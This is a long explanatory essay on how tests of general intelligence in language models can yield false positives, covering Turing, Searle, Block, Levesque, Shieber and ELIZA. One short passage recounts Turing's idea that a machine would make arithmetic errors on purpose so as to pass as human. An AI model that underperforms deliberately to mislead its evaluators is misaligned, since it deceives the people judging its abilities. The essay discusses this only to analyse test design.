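# Testing language models for general intelligence without being fooled by imitation or by the human tendency to see minds

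## What is a false positive in a test of general intelligence?

A false positive in a test of general intelligence is a system that passes without having general intelligence. A false negative is a system that has it but fails for some other reason, such as an awkward answer format. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The term describes what a system can do, not whether it is conscious. Researchers now look for general intelligence mainly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in text and produce text in reply.

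False positives are the more pressing worry with language models, because developers train the models on human writing, which is full of the signs people use to recognise intelligence in one another.

### The imitation game

The idea of testing a machine by conversation goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes an "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man replaces the woman, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. People now call this version the Turing test. Turing expected that in about fifty years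 a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that anyone who tried to settle that question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would end up conducting an opinion poll. The game's results can be counted, and because the players communicate by typing, their looks and voices can't affect the outcome. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads the test as a way of judging whether something is intelligent, and denies that Turing meant it as a definition of intelligence. On that reading, the test can produce false positives, which would be impossible if "intelligent" simply meant able to pass it.

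Turing saw the danger of empty repetition and relied on follow-up questions to detect it. He pointed out that examiners already use a two-person version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it would not scan, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would.

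### Why the signs of intelligence are cheap for a language model

A language model has been trained on many conversations of that sort. In pretraining, the first stage, a program splits an enormous body of human text into short units called tokens. It gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across the whole body of text. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again. Rapaport, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, calls the result a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far. In post-training, a later stage, developers reward the model for answers that people like or that turn out to be correct.

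In human writing, a worked proof is a sign that the author could prove the theorem, and a patient explanation of a joke is a sign that the author got it. Pretraining rewards a model for matching such text, whether or not the model has the ability the human author needed to write it. Imitation here means producing the signs of an ability, learned from examples, without having the ability. A pretrained model may do more than imitate, because a system that can do the mathematics will predict the next line of a proof better than one that cannot. But a reader can't tell from a line of proof alone whether the system that wrote it can do the mathematics.

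### What a pass might show

A good performance might support any of three claims, which people easily confuse: that the system seems human, that it is generally capable, or that it understands what its symbols mean. The philosopher John Searle held that such understanding is more than producing the right symbols.

A system may seem more human when it performs worse. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy at arithmetic would otherwise give it away. Passing this way shows that a system seems human, but gives no evidence about its general ability.

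*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to use information to pursue many different goals in many kinds of environment. This ability comes in degrees, and the paper argues that any single scale for it would have to weight those goals and environments arbitrarily. Anyone who claims that a test gave a false positive therefore has to say how broad an ability the test was supposed to detect.

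Construct validity is a term from psychology, now also used in AI research, for how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject. Most articles defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the results are weak evidence about those.

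### Three routes to a wrong pass

A system without general intelligence can pass the test by imitation. According to an article in The Conversation, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case in 1981, a machine with a prewritten human-like response to every possible input.

The judge can also cause a false positive. Over-attribution occurs when a human judge credits a system with more intelligence, understanding or feeling than the evidence supports, a habit that psychologists have studied. Rapaport separates credulous judges from incredulous ones, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user who chats and takes the replies at face value will pass the same system that an expert looking for mistakes would fail.

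The remaining kind of false positive is a real but narrow success mistaken for a general one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that chess programs beat every human at chess but cannot find their way to city hall. They make the same point about IQ tests. Language models now score above the human average on these tests, but the link between solving such puzzles and coping with the wider world is at best a correlation observed only in humans. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the related fallacy of assuming that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human's.

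Each cause of false positives needs a different fix. Scoring with an answer key instead of a human judge removes over-attribution, but a system that has memorised the answers can still pass. A system can't have memorised the answers to newly written questions, but it may answer them all correctly and be good at nothing else.

### The mimicry argument

The most exact account of why a copied sign loses its value as evidence comes from a debate about machine consciousness. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) uses the example of the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the toxic monarch and is therefore avoided by predators that avoid monarchs. The monarch is the original, the viceroy is the mimic, and the predator is the receiver. The original has an observable trait, S1 (the wing pattern), that reliably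 goes with a further feature, F (toxicity). The mimic has a similar trait, S2, because of how receivers, who treat S1 as a sign of F, respond to the resemblance. This explanation is what makes the resemblance mimicry, unlike that of a cloud that happens to look like a dog, and F in the mimic plays no direct part in it.

Schwitzgebel and Pober then apply the scheme to ChatGPT's statement that the capital of California is Sacramento. When a person writes this sentence, it indicates that they know the fact. ChatGPT writes it because training fitted its output to human-written sentences so that readers would find it meaningful. If those sentences had been different, ChatGPT's output would have been different too, even if the capital were still Sacramento. We therefore need further support to infer from the sentence that ChatGPT knows the fact.

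Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude only that S2 is not normally enough to infer F in a mimic, so the inference fails for the important range of AI systems that are mimics. This does not show that F is absent. A viceroy might happen to be toxic to some predator, and a language model might match human text by acquiring internal states like those of humans. But anyone who claims F must provide separate evidence of it or show that S2 could not arise without it. Schwitzgebel and Pober also grant that models are less than pure mimics when post-training rewards correct answers and successful action, though they hold that the core of what the models do still comes from pretraining. The strength of the argument will depend on how far training moves from matching text towards succeeding at tasks.

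The argument about mimicry was developed for consciousness, and it applies to capability with one large change. On most views, no performance is itself consciousness, whereas general intelligence is an ability to perform. A system that solved every unfamiliar problem anyone set it would have that ability, whatever its history. The possibility of mimicry therefore gives us much more reason to doubt the usual signs of an ability, such as a fluent explanation or an assured tone, than to doubt a long record of success at the tasks themselves.

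*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that if a machine matched humans in every interaction, anyone who treated it differently would have to appeal to something outside the interaction. Schwitzgebel and Pober appeal to the system's history, and they defend this as a point about evidence rather than about what minds are made of. Their position is more useful to a tester, who sees only a sample of the system's behaviour, because how the system came to behave that way affects how far to trust the behaviour not yet seen.

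### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much false positives weaken a pass as evidence of generality. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are general and 900 are imitators, so a system picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being general. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the general systems pass some test. If half of the imitators also pass, there are 90 passes by general systems and 450 by imitators, and a pass raises the probability of generality from 10 per cent to 90/540, or about 17 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the imitators pass, they account for 45 passes, and the probability rises to 90/135, or about 67 per cent. The difference is due entirely to the imitators' pass rate, since the general systems' pass rate is the same in both cases.

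A tester can lower that rate further by making the test very strict, but a very strict test will also fail many general systems. In the last row below, 1 per cent of imitators and 30 per cent of general systems pass. All the figures are illustrative.

| General systems that pass | Imitators that pass | Probability of generality after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
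| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |

A pass on the strict test is the best evidence in the table that a system is general. Because 70 of the 100 general systems fail the test, a fail is very weak evidence against generality, lowering the probability that a system is general only from 10 per cent to 7.

A dispute in *Nature* concerns the same quantities. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They relied on increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises as adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They argued that the best models already meet the first two tiers, and that people judge each other by the same standard. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) replied that the two cases differ because human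 behaviour has no rival explanation to intelligence, whereas a language model's behaviour could also be explained by the known process of predicting tokens.

Vannacci is right that the same answer can be weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person, but his remedy goes too far. He would accept that a system has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. A computer's mechanism explains everything the computer does, including anything it does intelligently, so his standard would give a false negative for every generally intelligent computer. Chen and colleagues, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, observe that people would credit a disembodied alien on the radio with intelligence. They meant the example to show that intelligence doesn't need a body. It gives weaker support for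 judging models by their answers, because nobody trained the alien on human text.

### Five questions for any test

Nobody knows the true pass rates, because no one has a set of systems already known to be general or not. A tester can still ask five questions about a test's design to estimate whether it raises or lowers those rates.

1. *Who or what decides the score?* A human judge brings in over-attribution. An answer key does not, but it restricts the test to questions with answers that someone can write down in advance.

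2. *Could the answers have been learned?* Test items may appear in a model's training data, exactly or in close copies, which researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues warn that this is likely even when developers act in good faith.

3. *Would a system known to lack the ability pass?* Testers can often check this directly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer requests under a company's rules and the scoring depends largely on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, call for no change to the database. A program that did nothing whatever therefore passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, and 6 per cent of the retail ones.

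4. *How far does a pass extend beyond the items?* GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, and ask for more clarity where people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning at large.

5. *Would a capable system fail?* Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way very different from a human's and lose his game for that reason. The Conversation gives a plainer case: developers often train chatbots to announce that they are AI, which ends the game at once whatever the system can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the mismatch to be lasting. AI systems, in their view, will combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make, so a blunder on an easy question does not by itself show that general intelligence is missing.

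## Does Searle's argument rule out every behavioural test?

A behavioural test judges a system only by what it does. Better questions and stricter scoring can make such a test harder to pass by imitation, but they won't help if no performance could show what the tester wants to know. Searle (1980) took that view of understanding in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He argued that a computer could answer questions as well as any person without understanding the questions or its answers. This does not undermine tests of general intelligence, because general intelligence is a matter of ability, and Searle grants that the computer is able to answer. A machine that answers everything from a stored list is a more direct threat to those tests, and arithmetic can largely settle whether such a machine could exist.

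### The Chinese room

Searle argued against a claim he called "strong AI", which holds that a computer running the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers who are asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer, because its programmers had supplied it with general information about restaurants. Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

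1. He sits locked in a room. He reads English but knows no Chinese, which looks to him like "meaningless squiggles".
2. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing. They call it a "script", and it plays the part of the program's information about restaurants.
3. They pass in a second batch, the "story", with rules in English for matching it to the first.
4. They pass in a third batch, the "questions". Further English rules tell him which Chinese characters to send back in response to which others. The people outside call the rules "the program" and the characters he sends back "answers", but he doesn't know this.
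5. The rules identify every character by its shape alone. In time he follows them so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's.

The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers in the two languages seem equally good to them, but he understands only the English. When he answers in Chinese, he has the same input, output and program as the computer. Searle argued that if these don't make him understand Chinese, they can't make the computer understand it either.

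Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, along with that of his car and his adding machine. In his view, they lack intentionality, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something, as a belief can be about hamburgers.

### The argument in three premises

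In later work, Searle restated the argument as a short proof:

- Programs are syntactic: they handle symbols according to their form.
- Minds have semantic contents: thoughts mean something.
- Syntax by itself does not suffice for semantics.
- Therefore, running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

Few people dispute the first two premises. The third is controversial, and the Chinese room is the main reason for believing it. Searle also supported it in the 1980 paper by arguing that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so we have no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

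Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He denied only that running the right program is enough for understanding. He thought that machines can think, since "we are precisely such machines", and that an artificial brain with the right causal powers would think too.

### The systems reply

Searle collected the common replies and labelled them by the universities where he had heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Computer scientists find this idea natural because they wouldn't expect a processor to understand the program it runs.

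Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the characters, does every step in his head and works outdoors. Everything in the system would then be part of him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders then suggested that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because in the English one the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one only links "squiggle squiggle" to "squoggle squoggle". He added that if the right input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, because at some level of description it processes information.

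The answer about memorising works only if no part of a man can understand what the man himself doesn't. But a part can have an ability that its owner lacks. A person's immune system, for example, can tell apart viruses that the person has never heard of. So the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system is ignorant. The systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands, either. Its defenders' only reason to think so is that the system gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute.

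### The robot reply and symbol grounding

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. They said the robot would have genuine understanding if the program made it walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle pointed out that this reply already concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols, because it adds causal contact with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters reaching him now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before.

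The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle that symbols alone mean nothing to the system that handles them, but he thought contact with the world could give them meaning. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more characters and never to the things they stand for. In his view, a system could solve the problem by tying some words to an ability to recognise things by sight or touch, and building other meanings from those. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn what a zebra is from a description.

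Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a candidate must match a person in dealing with physical objects as well as in conversation. He argued that the Chinese room does not work against a robot that passes this test, because turning light into signals is a physical process, not a step in a program. If the man in the room only receives the signals, he is not doing everything the robot does, and if he also turned the light into signals himself, he would actually be seeing.

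Harnad's argument weakens Searle's answer to the robot reply because the man does only part of the system's work, so his failure to understand is poor evidence about whether the whole system understands. The argument does not show that a robot would understand.

The Total Turing Test would also reduce false positives, since copying the form of human text would be little help in repairing a bicycle. But it would produce many more false negatives. A system might do well at a vast range of intellectual tasks and still fail because it had no hands. General intelligence doesn't obviously require a human range of movement, so testers need a reason to require a body.

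### The brain-simulator reply

One objection to Searle's argument imagines a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while that person reads a story and answers questions about it. If the machine running this program doesn't understand the story, it's hard to see how the speaker can. Searle replied by imagining a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. A man looks up in an English rule book which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers eventually come out of the pipes. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a computer simulation of lactation wouldn't produce milk.

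If a perfect copy of the brain's organisation can lack understanding, then studying a model's internals can't reveal understanding any more than watching its behaviour can. Searle left it to science to find out which causal powers of the brain matter, and until someone does, a tester can't check for them.

The comparison with milk also shows the limit of Searle's objection. Although a simulated cow gives no milk, a simulated calculator gives the right sum, which is as useful as any other. General intelligence, as a capability, is like the sum. An accurate translation is just as useful whether or not anything in the program that produced it understood the text.

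### The other-minds reply

Another reply from Yale was that we know other people understand things only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we should credit it with understanding too. Searle dismissed this briefly, saying that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, whereas the reply was about how we know that they do.

A tester, however, wants to know how to tell whether a machine has intentionality. Searle addressed this in his answer to the "combination reply", which imagined a robot with a brain-like computer and behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. He agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute intentionality to this robot if we knew nothing more about it, but said we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He thought we attribute intentionality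 to apes and dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and can see that they are made of much the same stuff as us.

Even Searle accepted behaviour as some evidence of understanding, though further knowledge can cancel it. Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument has the same structure, but in their version a history of copying human signs cancels the evidence. Their condition is more useful to a tester because it distinguishes between machines, whereas Searle's discounts the behaviour of every program, including one that had never been exposed to human sentences and worked out its answers for itself.

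Searle said explicitly that his argument does not limit what a machine can do. He wrote that his adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he thought a system could match a native speaker's input and output without understanding Chinese. A tester who accepts his whole argument can still test for general intelligence, but cannot report a pass as proof of understanding.

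### Block's lookup-table machine

Ned Block's imaginary machine is more troubling for that tester because his argument concerns intelligence itself. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person cleverer than another. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, he first improved Turing's test on its defenders' behalf by replacing the judge's verdict with a definition. Under this definition, a system is intelligent in conversation if it can keep replying sensibly, whatever anyone types to it. He then described a machine that meets the definition but has no intelligence.

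Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing, and Block's programmers list every one in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at a teletype. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge types.

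Block wrote that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He compared it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't judge the man's own ability from those games.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, but he didn't require a machine to work as we do. Martians with very different mental processes could be fully intelligent, and so could a computer whose makers had given it general methods of learning and problem-solving. The lookup machine doesn't count as intelligent because its processing lacks a certain "richness", which Block admitted he couldn't define. Unlike Searle, he allowed that some systems that merely manipulate symbols are intelligent.

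General intelligence includes doing well at unfamiliar tasks, and the lookup machine is never tested on one, because its programmers have already worked through every case. If the conversation runs a minute over the hour, the machine has no answer stored. A defender of capability tests might say that a machine able to answer anything for an hour is capable for that hour, but its pass is still a false positive if anyone takes it to show an ability to handle things nobody prepared for.

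*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block considered a judge who asks about the latest events in the Middle East. He said the programmers could meet this question by imitating a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. Typing in the morning's headlines would not help the judge either, because the list already covers everything that anyone could type. No single question could therefore expose a machine with a complete list, so the remaining issue is whether such a list could exist.

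### How big would the table be?

Block raised the problem of size himself. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred. The list would then have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He thought this didn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

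He also suggested ways to shrink the machine. Instead of a list of whole conversations, it could store a branching tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might say. It could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and it could imitate someone who is bored or rambling. It could add tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychotherapist by responding to keywords.

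The tree helps less than one might expect, because it still ends in 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge makes fifty of the hundred remarks and has 10¹⁵ choices each time. Even with only a hundred choices each time, it would end in 10¹⁰⁰ branches.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque used a simpler task to show what these sizes mean. He replaced the Chinese room with a "summation room", where a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return each total. The man uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on through the list. After the twentieth number, he reaches the page with the total printed on it and copies it out.

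The man with Book A gives correct sums without adding, just as Searle gives correct answers in Chinese without understanding it. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even by Levesque's estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table below compares tasks by the size of a complete lookup table. The first row and the conversation tree are simple calculations, and the rest follow Levesque's and Block's figures.

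| Task | Entries needed | Could anyone store them? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two 2-digit numbers | 10⁴ | Yes, in a small book |
| Adding two 6-digit numbers | 10¹² | With difficulty on a home computer of 2009 |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | At the limit of what anyone could build in 2009 |
| Adding twenty 10-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | No |
| An hour's conversation, stored as a tree | 10⁷⁵⁰ | No |
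| An hour's conversation, stored as a list | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | No |

A partial table would not be enough for Book A. If the table held 10²⁰ of the answers, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Levesque then described Book B, which could exist and would be no longer than a pamphlet. It starts with a ten-by-ten grid that gives the sum of any two digits. The first procedure uses the grid to add a single digit to a three-digit number, including the carrying. The second repeats this down a column of twenty digits. The third works through the ten columns from right to left, writing down one digit at each step and carrying the rest. He argued that someone who memorises Book B has actually learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

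Levesque used this to attack Searle's answer to the systems reply. Some books, such as a very full English–Chinese manual, would teach Chinese to anyone who memorised them, though the manual relies on the reader's English. Searle needs a book that produces perfect Chinese conversation and that a man could memorise *without* learning Chinese. Levesque claims that no such book could exist, because the books that obviously teach nothing are impossibly large, and any book small enough to exist would have to contain the real method for conversing in Chinese.

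The summation room is a good argument about ability. Book B doesn't contain the answers, so anyone who gets them from it must be working them out. Levesque recognised that ruling out one enormous table doesn't rule out every devious method. Inferring a real method from right answers is also harder for conversation than the addition example suggests, because nobody can point to a short list of rules for conversation.

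The case about understanding is weaker. Searle could accept that the man with Book B can add, as Searle's own adding machine can, and still say that the man doesn't know what the numerals stand for. Levesque has shown how the right answers can be evidence of a method, but Searle and his critics were already arguing about whether following the method amounts to understanding.

### A long test as statistical proof

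In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned the same physical limit into an argument for behavioural testing. He suggests that people who reject the Turing test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy who wants a day off school can fake the symptoms. Its supporters think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. It would be silly to say that a man who has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian is only pretending to be fluent. General intelligence, understood as an ability, is much more like fluency, provided that an hour's performance shows an ability that would last beyond the hour.

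Shieber agrees with Block that a lookup machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But Block's objection is to how the machine works internally, because it memorises everything and works nothing out. Shieber argues that the test itself can reveal whether a machine works this way, if we accept a statistical proof instead of a logical one and make a very weak assumption about what is physically possible. The size of a lookup machine grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so passing a long enough test rules out any lookup machine that could fit in the universe.

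On Block's figures, there are 10¹⁵ choices for each remark, so the tree has 10¹⁰⁵ branches by the judge's seventh remark, more than Levesque's count of atoms.

Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science, where one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable challenges. Suppose a woman claims she can tell two brands of cola apart by taste. A friend tosses a coin to choose a brand, pours it out of her sight, and asks her to name it. Someone guessing would be right half the time, but would get twenty right in a row only about once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers wouldn't logically prove that she can taste the difference, but they would convince almost anyone.

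The chance that a machine has a stored reply to each remark matters as much as the number of remarks. A machine with stored replies to 90 per cent of the remarks that judges tend to make would get through a hundred of them about once in 38,000 attempts. With replies to 99 per cent, it would get through more than a third of the time. Either machine might have replies to only a minute fraction of all *possible* remarks, because human judges don't choose at random from everything that can be said. They ask about the weather, childhood memories and favourite films, so a modest stock of replies can cover much of what they ask.

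Shieber defeats Block's argument but leaves open the possibility that another succeeds. He doesn't try to refute the Chinese room, which he thinks rests on an article of faith "too woolly to argue against". A limit on storage also doesn't rule out the hybrid that Block suggested, which combines a small stock of replies with a bag of tricks. Block thought such a machine might do as well in conversation as most people, since many people don't listen very carefully.

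### Language models in the room

Searle said his argument covered any computer program, so it covers language models too. A person could in principle run one by hand. For a model with a trillion internal numbers, each used in one multiplication and one addition, someone doing one operation a second would take about 60,000 years to produce a single token. We can't easily form a reliable intuition about what such a system understands. The logic of Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, but much of its persuasiveness comes from picturing a man with a manageable rule book.

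A language model is not a complete lookup table. A trillion numbers could not store a separate reply to each of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible opening sentences, let alone to what follows. When a model gives a good answer to a question that is not in its training data, it must be using some more compact method. It may still have memorised many common questions and their answers, so the size estimates are better evidence about its performance on unusual questions than on common ones.

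Rapaport notes that among people who believe language models have passed Turing's test, some take this as a sign of intelligence, while others hold, in line with Searle's argument, that a model can pass without being intelligent. Rapaport thinks that models may not be intelligent, and that whether we *take* them to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He also sees no scientific reason why AI can't succeed completely. It would fail only if someone showed that an essential part of cognition is not computable, and he finds no generally accepted argument for this. Searle instead objected that even if a computer could reproduce every cognitive process, it would only simulate understanding.

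Rapaport's position is more useful for understanding how people will treat machines than for finding out what a machine can do, because people can take a system to be intelligent for bad reasons. He recognises this danger, and argues that passing a Turing test is irrelevant to the moral and social problems of taking a model's output at face value.

Searle's argument is about meaning, and the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have defended language models on that point. They argue that the models' internal states represent the world in the sense required by several leading theories of mental representation, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the dispositions to act that go with beliefs and desires. If they are right about representation, a model is more than syntax. Searle would presumably reply, as he did to the brain simulator objection,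 that a formal copy of a meaningful structure is still only formal.

Harnad's dictionary suggests a different worry, that a model trained only on text learns words only from other words. Many models now also take in images, which gives them some of the contact with the world that the dictionary lacks. Searle's answer to the robot reply would also apply to these models, because the images reach them as more numbers.

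### Designing tests around the two arguments

Searle's argument mainly affects how testers describe their results. A test can show that a system translates accurately or solves unfamiliar problems in many fields. To claim that the system also understands, the tester needs a theory of what understanding is and has to defend it against the Chinese room argument, however much the test questions are refined.

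To guard against Block's machine, a tester should choose tasks with far more possible versions than the system could store, and pick the versions at random. Adding two two-digit numbers is a poor test of addition because a system could memorise all 10,000 sums. Adding twenty ten-digit numbers is a better test because there are too many possible sums to store.

The limit has to apply to everything the system can use. Levesque notes that we would want to stop the man in the summation room from phoning a friend or using a calculator, though we might allow him pencil and paper. A model with access to the web can draw on much more stored information than it holds itself, and one with a human helper can pass on the helper's intelligence, as Jones does with the grandmasters.

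Longer tests also produce more false negatives. Someone who can add perfectly well may make a mistake in a column of twenty ten-digit numbers, and Block observes that few people could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years. A tester who demands a perfect score on very long tasks measures stamina and care as well as the ability being tested. A better method is to give many tasks of moderate length, each drawn from a very large set, and to allow about as many mistakes as a competent person would make.

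Limiting a system's storage does not stop a narrow system from passing a test. A pocket calculator stores almost nothing and uses a real method, and it would pass a test made up of random ten-digit sums however long the test ran.

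## How readily do people see minds in machines?

Few people would credit a pocket calculator with a mind, however many sums it got right. Yet some users confided in ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist, which did little more than rearrange what they typed. Psychologists call the habit of ascribing human qualities to non-human things anthropomorphism. It matters for any test with a human judge, but people can believe a machine has feelings without believing it has much ability, or believe it is able without believing it has feelings. Only overestimating its ability leads directly to a false positive in a test of general intelligence.

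### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared his program to a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and politely asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He could do the same with any sentence beginning "I am".

ELIZA works from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. The psychotherapist comes from the best-known script, DOCTOR. Weizenbaum explained the rules with the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

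1. The program looks up each word in its list of keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns stored under "you". One of them, (0 YOU 0 ME), fits any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me", because 0 stands for any number of words.
3. The pattern cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. A rule attached to the pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), puts the third part into a stock phrase. ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you".

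ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" ranks above "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" often have a particular person in mind. ELIZA therefore responds with a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. When the same pattern comes up again, the program uses the next reply on its list, which makes the repetition harder to notice.

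The most impressive line in Weizenbaum's sample conversation comes from ELIZA's rule for sentences without a keyword. When the user types the single word "Bullies", the program prints a stock opening followed by a stored earlier sentence containing "my". The result is a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here, and it looks like a therapist's insight.

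ELIZA's side of this conversation is genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers got Weizenbaum's original code running again and reproduced the published dialogue in all but two places. The user's side is less reliable, because the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several versions of the conversation and finds signs that someone tidied it up for publication. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father and never mentions her mother.

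### What ELIZA's users made of it

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so credited the program with knowledge and insight that it lacked.

Weizenbaum also reported in *ELIZA* that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that the program wasn't human, though he didn't say how many. His most famous example is his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. He wrote in 1976 that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

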